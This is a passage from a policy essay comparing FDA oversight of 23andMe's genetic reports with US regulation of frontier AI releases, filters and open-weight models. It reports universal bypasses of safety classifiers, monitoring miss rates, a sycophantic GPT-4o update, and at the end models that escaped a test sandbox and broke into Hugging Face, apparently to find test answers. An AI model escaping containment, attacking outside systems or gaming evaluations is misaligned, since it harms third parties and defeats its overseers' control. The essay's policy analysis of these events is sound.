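| August 2023 | 41 more BRCA variants | Over 99% correct readings in repeat runs at two laboratories | Still misses most BRCA variants in most ethnic groups |

The BRCA and drug-response results, which had worried the FDA most in 2013, were the last to return to the market. 23andMe applied for authorization of its BRCA report in September 2017 and received it 182 days later, according to the FDA's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025). The laboratory evidence was similar to that for earlier reports. Harris (2018), in *FDA Authorizes First Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Test for Cancer*, gives the company's figures of more than 99% for both agreement with sequencing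 and repeatability.

The labelling rules were stricter. The company has to state what proportion of harmful variants the test detects in a specified population. The page customers see before choosing to open the result must also explain what "no variants detected" means.

The FDA limited what drug-response reports could claim. According to the agency, the 2018 report could indicate that a customer might process some medicines unusually, but could not link her variants to any particular medicine or predict her response to one. In 2020 the FDA cleared a wider version that named two medicines, the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel and the antidepressant citalopram.

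The 2023 BRCA clearance took 272 days, according to the database entry *K223597*. For most of the 41 added variants, the laboratories repeatedly tested DNA from one carrier and two non-carriers. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* excludes runs that gave no reading from its scores, so one BRCA2 variant scored 100% even though 7 of 162 runs on the carrier's DNA gave no reading. A missing reading is much safer than a wrong one, but a customer would still want to know about it. The summary lists 44 variants but also includes a warning, apparently left over from 2018, that the report "detects only three variants".

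Releasing a claim in parts has its own danger. A partial report could be worse for a woman than none, because if she tests negative for three BRCA variants she may think she has no harmful BRCA variants at all, whereas with no report she would know she hadn't been tested.

### Adding reports without another review

The FDA gradually stopped reviewing every addition, exempting carrier tests in 2017 and additional health-risk reports in 2018. RAPS compared the health-risk proposal to an FDA pilot for medical software, in which the agency assessed how a company designs and maintains its software and then let it market low-risk products.

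The 2018 exemption also left out the four kinds of test that the 2017 classification excluded, such as prenatal and drug-response tests. BRCA reports have their own device type, and companies still have to apply before selling them.

The exemption order in the Federal Register (2018) lists what the FDA generally considers before dropping a review requirement. One factor is whether that type of device has a significant history of false or misleading claims. The FDA had created this device type only in 2017, so it had almost no history, although the GAO's undercover calls had shown that the consumer genetics industry had a poor record. Another factor is whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt them, or whether such a change would add little risk. A new frontier model fails both parts of this second test, because its users cannot see that it has become better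 at hacking, and the increase in risk may be large.

In 2023, the FDA took a narrower approach to BRCA, approving a plan that lets 23andMe add variants without another application. Each new variant must be a small DNA change in one of the same two genes, and research must have firmly linked it to hereditary cancer. The test for each variant must meet the usual 99% accuracy standard and give 99% correct readings at each of two laboratories. Customers who have chosen to see their BRCA report get an email when it changes.

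A plan like this would suit routine changes to an AI product better than a general exemption would. For example, Anthropic retrained a filter after the June directive. A regulator could agree in advance that the company may install a new filter if it blocks at least 99% of a known set of attacks and interrupts no more than a fixed share of harmless requests. Techopedia reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure for Anthropic's filter. Such a plan would not work for an entirely new model, because nobody could write the full list of tests before knowing what the model can do.

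### Releasing AI models to chosen users

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example of staging by capability. The company published four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and watched for misuse between releases. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before publishing the largest version. By then two graduate students had released their own model of the same size, so the delay no longer kept the capability from anyone.

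In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries by early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

On 9 June Anthropic staged a release by both user and capability, giving Glasswing partners Mythos 5 and the public the more restricted Fable 5. Separate AI programs called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities through distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also planned to offer selected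 biology researchers a version that lifts the biology and chemistry restrictions but keeps those on hacking.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages under pressure from two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, which asked the company to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

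CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given the "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and reports the official's view that companies alone decide when to release their models. This is hard to reconcile with Techopedia's account, in which Lutnick reportedly called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products, so it could hardly have treated such a call as optional.

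### What the delay is for

The FDA held back 23andMe's reports until the company had studies to support them. Without those studies, the BRCA report would have been no safer to sell in 2028 than in 2013, because the delay alone did not reduce the risk.

With AI models, the delay can be useful even if nobody learns anything new about the model. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. If the makers of a web browser get it two months before criminals do, they can find and repair flaws that the criminals would otherwise have exploited, which also protects people outside the programme once they install the repaired browser. This is a good reason to choose partners who maintain widely used software. One repair by them can protect millions of people, while a bank that checks its own systems mostly protects itself and its customers.

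The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, which was very short for this purpose. Software makers commonly get 90 days to fix a single flaw. Releasing the fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so users need more time to install it. Glasswing partners had longer with Mythos Preview, and they would keep their advantage after Fable 5 came out because Anthropic planned to keep the unrestricted model from the public.

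Staged AI releases produce some evidence. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards would block or delay legitimate users' normal work. Twenty companies can show this for the kinds of work they do. They are unlikely to show how criminals would attack the safeguards, because the selection process was meant to keep criminals out.

### What must be shown before a release widens

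23andMe knew that a variant its test identified with 98% accuracy would stay out of its reports. There is no comparable public rule for when an AI model can move from chosen partners to everyone. Executive Order 14409 sets no pass mark, and the government had not finished its standards when OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

In April Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it decided that it had met this condition, and published some of its reasons. Outside participants in its bug bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The condition was sensible, but Anthropic set it, judged whether it had been met and stood to earn money by deciding that it had.

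OpenAI's evidence was more mixed. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an attack that OpenAI's automated testing found. With the blocking safeguards switched off, a model under this attack solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as without the attack. The first version of the safeguards cut that to 10%, and an improved version cut it to zero. This is good evidence that the improved safeguards block the attack OpenAI knew about.

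The British institute also tested the safeguards and found universal bypasses for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the bypasses the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. GPT-5.6 still went on sale to the public. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department was still restricting Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic called narrow.

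Two facts could justify treating the two models differently. OpenAI had shown the British testers the safeguards' internal reasoning and live decisions, which real attackers would not see. And in tests on two web browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI also said that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting flaws, while using about a third as much output. Officials may have weighed all this carefully, but neither outsiders nor the next developer can tell.

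The government could publish its conditions for widening access without revealing any attack. It could require that independent testers, given a fixed number of hours and a fixed level of access, find no universal bypass that still works on the version going on sale. If partners get access before others, the government could allow wider access once they have repaired a stated share of the serious flaws they found, or after a maximum waiting time.

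### Whether a model's uses can be separated

The FDA could easily separate 23andMe's claims because the company had to write a report for each one, and leaving out the BRCA report did not change the Parkinson's report. An AI developer, by contrast, starts with a model that already has all its abilities, including some that nobody planned. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models were better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although it had not explicitly trained them for that task.

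Developers therefore have to restrict a model from outside by recognising forbidden requests, and their filters miss some. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk examples in biology and 80.6% in hacking. The company argues that a serious attack requires many steps, so an attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. At the hacking test's miss rate of 19.4%, three independent steps would all get through less than 1% of the time (0.194³ ≈ 0.007). But the steps are not independent for an attacker with a universal bypass, which may work on all of them, so both companies put a lot of effort into looking for such bypasses.

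Filters also interrupt people who are doing nothing wrong. Suppose that 4% of a million sessions trigger a filter, and that 100 of the million are real attacks. Even if the filter catches all 100, 39,900 of the 40,000 interrupted sessions are harmless. The same base-rate problem makes most positive results for a rare genetic variant wrong. Anthropic reduces the disruption by having another model answer, which is much better for the user than a refusal.

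A restriction works best when dangerous requests look different from ordinary ones, which is often not the case in biology. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain this was enough, so Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. A student revising for a chemistry exam may therefore lose access to Fable 5 even for harmless questions.

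Restricting medical advice would be harder still. A developer could block photographs of moles until it had evidence that the model assessed them accurately. But a question about a headache may come up during a conversation about work, and refusing to answer could stop a user from learning that he needs an ambulance. Review by claim is more practical for a separate health product such as ChatGPT Health, whose maker decides which functions to build. A regulator could first allow it to explain test results, then allow it to advise on how urgently a user needs care only after a study with real users.

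AI companies increasingly check who is asking for help with hacking as well as what they ask, because a hospital's security staff and a thief may ask exactly the same question about a weakness in the hospital's network. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. It relaxes some safeguards for those it accepts, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. This restricted stage has no planned end, since OpenAI continued to reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted users after the public launch. The arrangement resembles the older rule that patients could get certain genetic tests only through a doctor.

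### Who waits and who goes first

Approving a product's claims in stages treats customers equally. While the FDA held back the 41 BRCA variants, no customer could buy the longer report from 23andMe, and a woman with a family history of cancer could still get full sequencing through a clinic. Releasing a product to selected users first gives them something their competitors cannot buy. During early testing of Fable 5, the payments company Stripe reported that the model had made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A competitor without access would have had to pay a team to do the same work or wait for the model.

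Most customers lost little by waiting thirteen days, because they could keep using GPT-5.5. The delay matters more to a security team already under attack, and OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners", among others. As with the June directive, the case for making defenders wait is also weaker if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

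The selection of partners is the weakest part of the process. OpenAI expected access to GPT-5.6 to widen customer by customer, according to a memo that Techopedia cites. Officials who approve customers individually can reward allies and punish critics, and without published criteria an excluded company cannot show that it qualified. A fairer scheme would accept applications from any organisation that maintains widely used software or runs essential services. During the head start, partners could use the model only for defensive work, so a bank could test its network with it but not build a new product. The head start would end on a fixed date unless officials published a reason for extending it.

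## Routes around the rules

The FDA controlled what 23andMe could tell customers about their DNA, but customers were still free to download their data and have someone else interpret it. Other sellers avoided the rules for consumer tests by having a doctor approve each order, and 23andMe itself sold health reports abroad. Open-weight AI models leave a similar gap in the US government's review of frontier models. That gap is more dangerous because people can use a downloaded model to attack others.

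### Raw data and outside interpreters

A raw data file lists the positions a chip has read and the customer's bases at each one. It means little to most people until someone connects the variants to research. Promethease, a popular website for interpreting these files, compared a customer's file with SNPedia, a wiki of published genetic studies, and produced a personal report for $5.

Demand for such services grew after 23andMe withdrew its health reports in 2013, according to *Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services* (Wang, Cahill and colleagues, 2017). *Third party interpretation of raw genetic data* (Badalato, Kalokairinou and Borry, 2017) also describes interpretation websites multiplying after regulation. Consumer testing was growing quickly in those years anyway, so the FDA's letter probably explains only part of the increase.

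Two surveys suggest that keen customers used these services heavily. Of 478 people who had taken a consumer test and were surveyed by Wang's team in 2016, 321 (67%) had used an outside service to interpret their raw data, and 81% of those users had tried Promethease. In a second survey, of about 1,100 customers, 89% had downloaded their data and 94% of the downloaders (about 84% of the sample) had used an outside service, according to The Conversation's *Consumer genetic testing customers stretch their DNA data further*.

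Both teams recruited through social media, and Wang's even posted on a forum about Promethease, so these shares are almost certainly too high for customers in general. But 23andMe had about nine million customers by 2020, and if only 5% of them had uploaded their data somewhere, that would still be 450,000 people.

Some customers had not set out to learn about disease. One, whom the researchers call Helen, took three genetic tests to research her family history and then heard about Promethease in a Facebook group. Promethease gave her thousands of entries on conditions for which her risk might be raised, from an eye disease to restless legs syndrome. The FDA, by contrast, had spent nine months reviewing 23andMe's reports on ten conditions.

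Other customers benefited. One of Wang's respondents learned from Promethease of a harmful BRCA1 variant, consulted a doctor, a genetic counsellor and a surgeon, and chose preventive surgery. At the time, 23andMe did not have permission to report any BRCA variant. But only 96 of the 321 users showed their results to a medical professional, so most judged the report without medical help, although false positives for rare variants are common in raw data. Of the 57 who went only to a primary care doctor, 13 said the doctor dismissed the results or took no interest.

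The FDA could probably have acted against both the sellers of raw data and the interpreters. It had already disregarded Illumina's research-only label in 2010, and 23andMe almost certainly knew what people did with raw data. A website that tells a customer she has a raised risk of a disease also appears to be a device under the FDA's reading of the law. Yet Greely observed in 2020 that the agency seemed to have ignored companies that only sold raw data or only interpreted it. *Who's on third?* (2019), a legal analysis of four federal agencies, concluded that their limited authority over interpreters could be appropriate if they clarified and used it.

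Regulating the interpreters alone would not solve the problem. Promethease got bad publicity when it wrongly told people they had a high risk of serious disease, but The Conversation's article traces those errors to the testing companies' data. A more useful rule would require testing companies to mark in the file which variants they have checked.

### A doctor's signature

The FDA mostly left laboratory-developed tests alone if a doctor ordered them, so a seller could avoid review by involving a doctor. Greely calls this an intermediate model and names Color, MyHeritage and Ancestry as companies that used it. Typically, the customer orders online and answers questions about her health, and a doctor who works with the company approves the order without meeting her.

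The doctor's involvement is worthwhile if he notices that a woman's family history calls for full sequencing, or explains what her result leaves out. But Greely estimates that getting genetic information with professional help costs two to five times as much as a consumer test. If the doctor approves every order, customers pay more and get no extra protection.

AI companies could similarly hire doctors to approve a chatbot's answers before patients see them, and then claim the exemption from device law for software that advises health professionals. A regulator could find out whether the review was real by checking how long the doctors spent on each answer and how many they changed, since a doctor who approves 200 answers an hour and changes none is not protecting patients.

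### Selling in another country

On 2 December 2014, a year after the FDA's warning letter, 23andMe began selling health reports in Britain. According to *Personal genome service launches in UK* (Wise, 2014), customers paid £125 for more than 100 reports on health and other traits, from Alzheimer's disease to male pattern baldness. Meek (2014) reported that only UK residents could buy the health reports, so Americans could not simply order them from the British website.

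The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said it had authority over 23andMe's kit but not over the testing service. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *DNA test kit offers consumers the chance to predict response to drugs* explains that EU rules classed the kit as a "low-risk device". The kit carried a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU standards, so 23andMe could sell it anywhere in the EU. The company tested the samples in American laboratories, which the MHRA regarded as a matter for US law.

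British law covered the kit and US laboratory law covered the quality of the readings, but neither regulator had approved the predictions of disease in the reports that British customers received.

The MHRA still obtained some concessions. In *23andMe*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Howe (2014) said the company had told the MHRA that it had removed many of the results that concerned the FDA. The MHRA had discussed the service with the FDA and exchanged information under a confidentiality agreement. 23andMe also agreed to share safety information that it might not otherwise have had to report. These steps were no substitute for a review of the evidence, but they cost little and required no new law.

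### The French ban

France tried to keep consumer genetic tests out altogether. It allows DNA tests only for purposes such as medical care, research or a court case, and anyone who buys a consumer test risks a fine of €3,750. According to Pouzyreff's (2026) report to the National Assembly, *Proposition de loi visant à garantir le droit d'accès aux origines personnelles*, the ban dates from 1994 and France is the only EU country that still forbids genealogy tests.

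Many people ignore the ban. Pouzyreff estimates that 100,000 to 200,000 French people use foreign tests each year and that two million are already in foreign databases. *In search of our origins* (Pajares y Sanchez and Vignau, 2026), an opinion for a national advisory council, gives slightly lower figures and says that the authorities never enforce the penalties. The ban also leaves French regulators with little control over how the foreign companies store and use the data.

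The French ban may still have put many people off testing. Two million is about 3% of the French population. The three largest American companies had about 26 million customers by 2020. If four-fifths of them lived in the United States, that would be about 6% of Americans, or somewhat less because some people tested with more than one company. Advertising or a stronger interest in genealogy may explain part of the difference, so the comparison cannot show how much the ban achieved.

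Both French reports favour legalising family history tests while keeping the ban on medical ones. Pouzyreff argues that the two can be separated because medical analysis is technically different and much more demanding. That is true of full sequencing, but a consumer chip reads variants for both purposes, and Helen's genealogy data was enough for Promethease to produce a health report. A French law would also have to restrict raw data downloads to keep the medical ban effective. In May 2026 the Assembly's law committee rejected the article that would have legalised the tests.

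### Models that anyone can download

The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a narrower exemption that covers only open-weight models made by US companies. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check which account was right. The difference may matter little, since the review is voluntary and a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for an American security test.

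Open models still trailed the best American ones when the exemption became known in August, but in hacking they were only months behind. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's September assessment of the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also called Zhipu. The developer found that the model could build complete working attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A closed model this capable would be an obvious candidate for review under Executive Order 14409.

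The two committees, both with Republican chairmen, mainly investigated how American businesses use Chinese models. They began in April 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and that one assistant built this way handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer, so regulators had no sale to notice.

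The committees found much of this use hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that developers have published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

### What the two files can do

Raw genetic data and open-weight models let people avoid review in the same way. The regulator examines a finished service, but the material needed to build an unreviewed one is freely available. A 23andMe customer could take her raw data to Promethease to be interpreted, and a company can build its own chatbot on downloaded weights.

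The harm falls on different people, however. A raw data file describes one person. If Helen misreads her results, she is the one most likely to suffer, though her relatives share some of her DNA. A weights file gives the model's full abilities to everyone who downloads it, and the victims of any misuse may never have heard of the model. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks in September and October on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

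Raw data is also less reliable than an authorised report, because the company has not checked most of it. But published weights are the model itself, and people who hold them can remove its safeguards. The FDA could have stopped new customers from getting their files by ordering 23andMe to close its download page. Cheung and Wang point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them or see where they have gone.

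The need for hardware provides some protection. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's national security. His employer publishes such models, but he has a point. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. But criminals can rent larger machines, and breaking into a bank does not require running a model for millions of users.

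### Controlling hosts and sellers

Regulators can still impose rules on businesses that distribute an open-weight model or build products on it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees want an AI "bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. They also want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A hospital could use the bill of materials to check whether a newly discovered fault in a model affected its software. The list would not help against attackers, who have no reason to declare the models they use.

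The government could also press websites to remove dangerous models. That would deter casual users and law-abiding companies, but a determined attacker could look for another copy. Cheung and Wang find that US law has no tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

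The reported exemption looks backwards, because the best time to control an open-weight model is before publication. Anthropic could add a better filter to Fable 5 after Amazon found a weakness, but a developer that publishes weights cannot force anyone to install a fix. An American company that plans to publish a highly capable model should face at least the same tests as one that keeps its weights private.

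Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarises their argument that open models increase competition and strengthen defences against hacking. Limits on American developers alone could also push more businesses towards Chinese models. A bill advancing in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). These are good reasons to leave most open models unrestricted, but they are weaker for the few that can build working attacks by themselves. A threshold based on measured ability could single those out.

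### International agreement

Only a few companies can build open-weight models near the frontier, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover much of the risk. Some Chinese scholars already favour limits. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University under which developers would register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish the most sensitive ones. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

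None of this is law, and the Chinese government has strong reasons to keep allowing publication. Developers around the world improve Chinese open models, which helps China make up for its shortage of advanced chips. However, China's commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, so China may restrict some models even without a treaty.

As a modest first step, governments could share information as the FDA and the MHRA do, warning each other about dangerous test results before a developer publishes a model. But an agreement that leaves out one capable country would protect people less than it would in genetics. Lax rules on genetic tests mainly endanger the people who order them, while a single developer outside an AI agreement can make a dangerous model available everywhere.

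### Accepting some leakage

Regulators can tolerate some evasion when most people use the reviewed product and those who avoid it bear most of the risk themselves. The FDA's rules improved the reports 23andMe's customers read, even though some customers also used Promethease. The same applies to medical advice from AI. If 95% of people with a worrying mole use a reviewed app, the review is worth having even if the other 5% don't. Regulators should also avoid limiting the reviewed product so much that people leave it, as some did after 2013.

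This reasoning fails for hacking, because attackers will look for the model with the fewest safeguards. Even if 99.9% of users choose a product with strong safeguards, the remaining 0.1% may include nearly everyone who wants to hack a bank.

Open-weight models also limit how long it is useful to hold back a closed one. If they catch up in five months, as Z.ai's did with Mythos Preview, organisations with early access have about 150 days. A software maker that takes the customary 90 days to fix a flaw leaves its customers two months to install the fix, and less if the flaw was found late. Developers and officials should therefore use the first weeks of restricted access to check the most widely used software.

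## Duties after a product is on the market

The FDA judged 23andMe's reports on the evidence available when the company applied. Its approval did not settle what would happen if the science changed, the company altered the test, or a customer was harmed, and it barely addressed the protection of customers' data. AI developers change their products much faster than 23andMe did, so duties after release matter more for them.

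### When the science changes

A genetic report can become wrong even though the customer's DNA and the laboratory's reading of it stay the same, because laboratories reclassify variants as evidence accumulates. The classes range from harmful to harmless, with a middle class for variants of uncertain significance. Mersch and colleagues (2018) counted the reclassifications at Myriad Genetics, an American laboratory that ran hereditary cancer tests on 1.45 million people between 2006 and 2016. Myriad sent out 59,955 amended reports. It reclassified only 0.7% of the variants it had first called harmful or probably harmful, but 7.7% of the uncertain ones. Of the uncertain variants it reclassified, about nine in ten proved harmless.

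A regulator can avoid most mistaken reports by allowing reports only on well-established variants, as the FDA did for BRCA. But early mistakes about variants can harm one group much more than others. Manrai and colleagues (2016) examined variants that laboratories had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. Several of the variants turned out to be harmless and fairly common among Black Americans, whom the original studies had mostly left out. Some patients had already received positive reports, and a reviewer who checked those reports against the research published at the time would have approved them.

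US law does not place a general duty on laboratories to review old results. Consumer companies could do this more easily than most laboratories because they have their customers' email addresses, and 23andMe already emails people when their BRCA report changes. It is harder for a chatbot's developer, which may have a record of its model giving a woman outdated advice about a variant but cannot easily tell whether she acted on the advice.

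### When the product changes

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The company decides whether a change meets this standard and keeps a written record of its reasons, which FDA inspectors can read. Under the agency's 2017 guidance on software, a change needs a new filing if it creates a new way for the device to cause serious harm or significantly alters the device's clinical performance, but a patch that only strengthens security normally doesn't.

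The company has to compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each reduce accuracy by half a percentage point could reduce it by five points in total without a single filing.

Repeated filings are a poor fit for software that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA agree to changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the agency's final December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a skin-cancer app might plan to retrain it on new photographs and commit to releasing the new version only if it still detects 95% of melanomas in a set of images kept out of training. The plan could not cover adding treatment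 recommendations, because the device must stay within its intended use. 23andMe's 2023 arrangement for adding BRCA variants works in the same way, and the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue learning after sale.

### Which model updates should count as a new product

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by November outside researchers were testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers also change models between named releases. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Customers saw the same product name throughout. The update released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a sample of users had looked good, though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

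California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" one. The report must include the model's intended uses and, for large developers, its catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two developers could use quite different tests. Device makers also judge their own changes, but they have to answer the FDA's questions.

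A common rule should depend on what a change does, since a small adjustment to the weights can matter more than a new version number. It might look like this:

| Change | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Repair to a safety filter | Release at once if it passes agreed tests, then notify the regulator |
| Retraining that alters tone or general behaviour | Release under a plan agreed in advance |
| New power to act, such as sending email or spending money | Review of that function |
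| Weaker safeguards | Full review |
| New underlying model, or a large rise in a dangerous ability | Full review |

The second row depends on a test that can detect when an update has made the model worse. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in a fraction *p*₁ of its answers, and the regulator wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to *p*₂. The number of answers needed from each version is about:

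*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Testers need about 2,300 answers from each version of a model to detect a doubling in the rate of a fault from 1% to 2%, and a developer could collect and grade that many for every update. They need about 235,000 from each version to detect a doubling from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Tests agreed in advance can therefore catch common faults, but the developer will learn of rare ones only from its users.

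### How device makers report harm

A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and publishes most of them in a searchable database.

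The reporting system misses many problems. In 1986 the GAO found that the FDA received reports of fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Reporting duties have since become stricter, but the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries that were kept out of its public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that more than a million incidents had been reported this way since 2016, and the FDA then ended the programme and released the data.

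Mandatory reporting finds only the harms that people notice and can attribute to a product, and stricter enforcement would not change that. When a faulty heart pump harms a patient in a hospital, staff can see the pump. But a woman whose genetic test wrongly reassured her about her cancer risk may develop cancer twelve years later, and neither she nor her doctor is likely to connect the two. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice is just as hard to trace, so regulators also need studies of users to find the harms that reporting misses.

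### State and EU duties on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois now require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. One remaining difference is that New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The state columns below draw mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

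| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ (presumption of systemic risk) |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
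| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The three states define a reportable incident in almost the same way. An incident is reportable if it involves death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model, or if it involves harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An incident without injury or damage is reportable only if the model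 deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition has a lower threshold and includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, and serious damage to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. The EU's fines are also far larger. A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined €600 million, while the American maximums are trivial for any company big enough to train a frontier model.

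Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers say. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor with no financial stake in them, give it unredacted documents, and publish a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law, including its own published framework, so a developer that promises little and keeps its promises can pass. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also mentions confidential channels and protection for employees who raise safety concerns. Employees may be outsiders' only source of information about an unreleased model.

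### The Hugging Face break-in

California's law faced its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed network, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting the network to the internet, got out, and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own tests.

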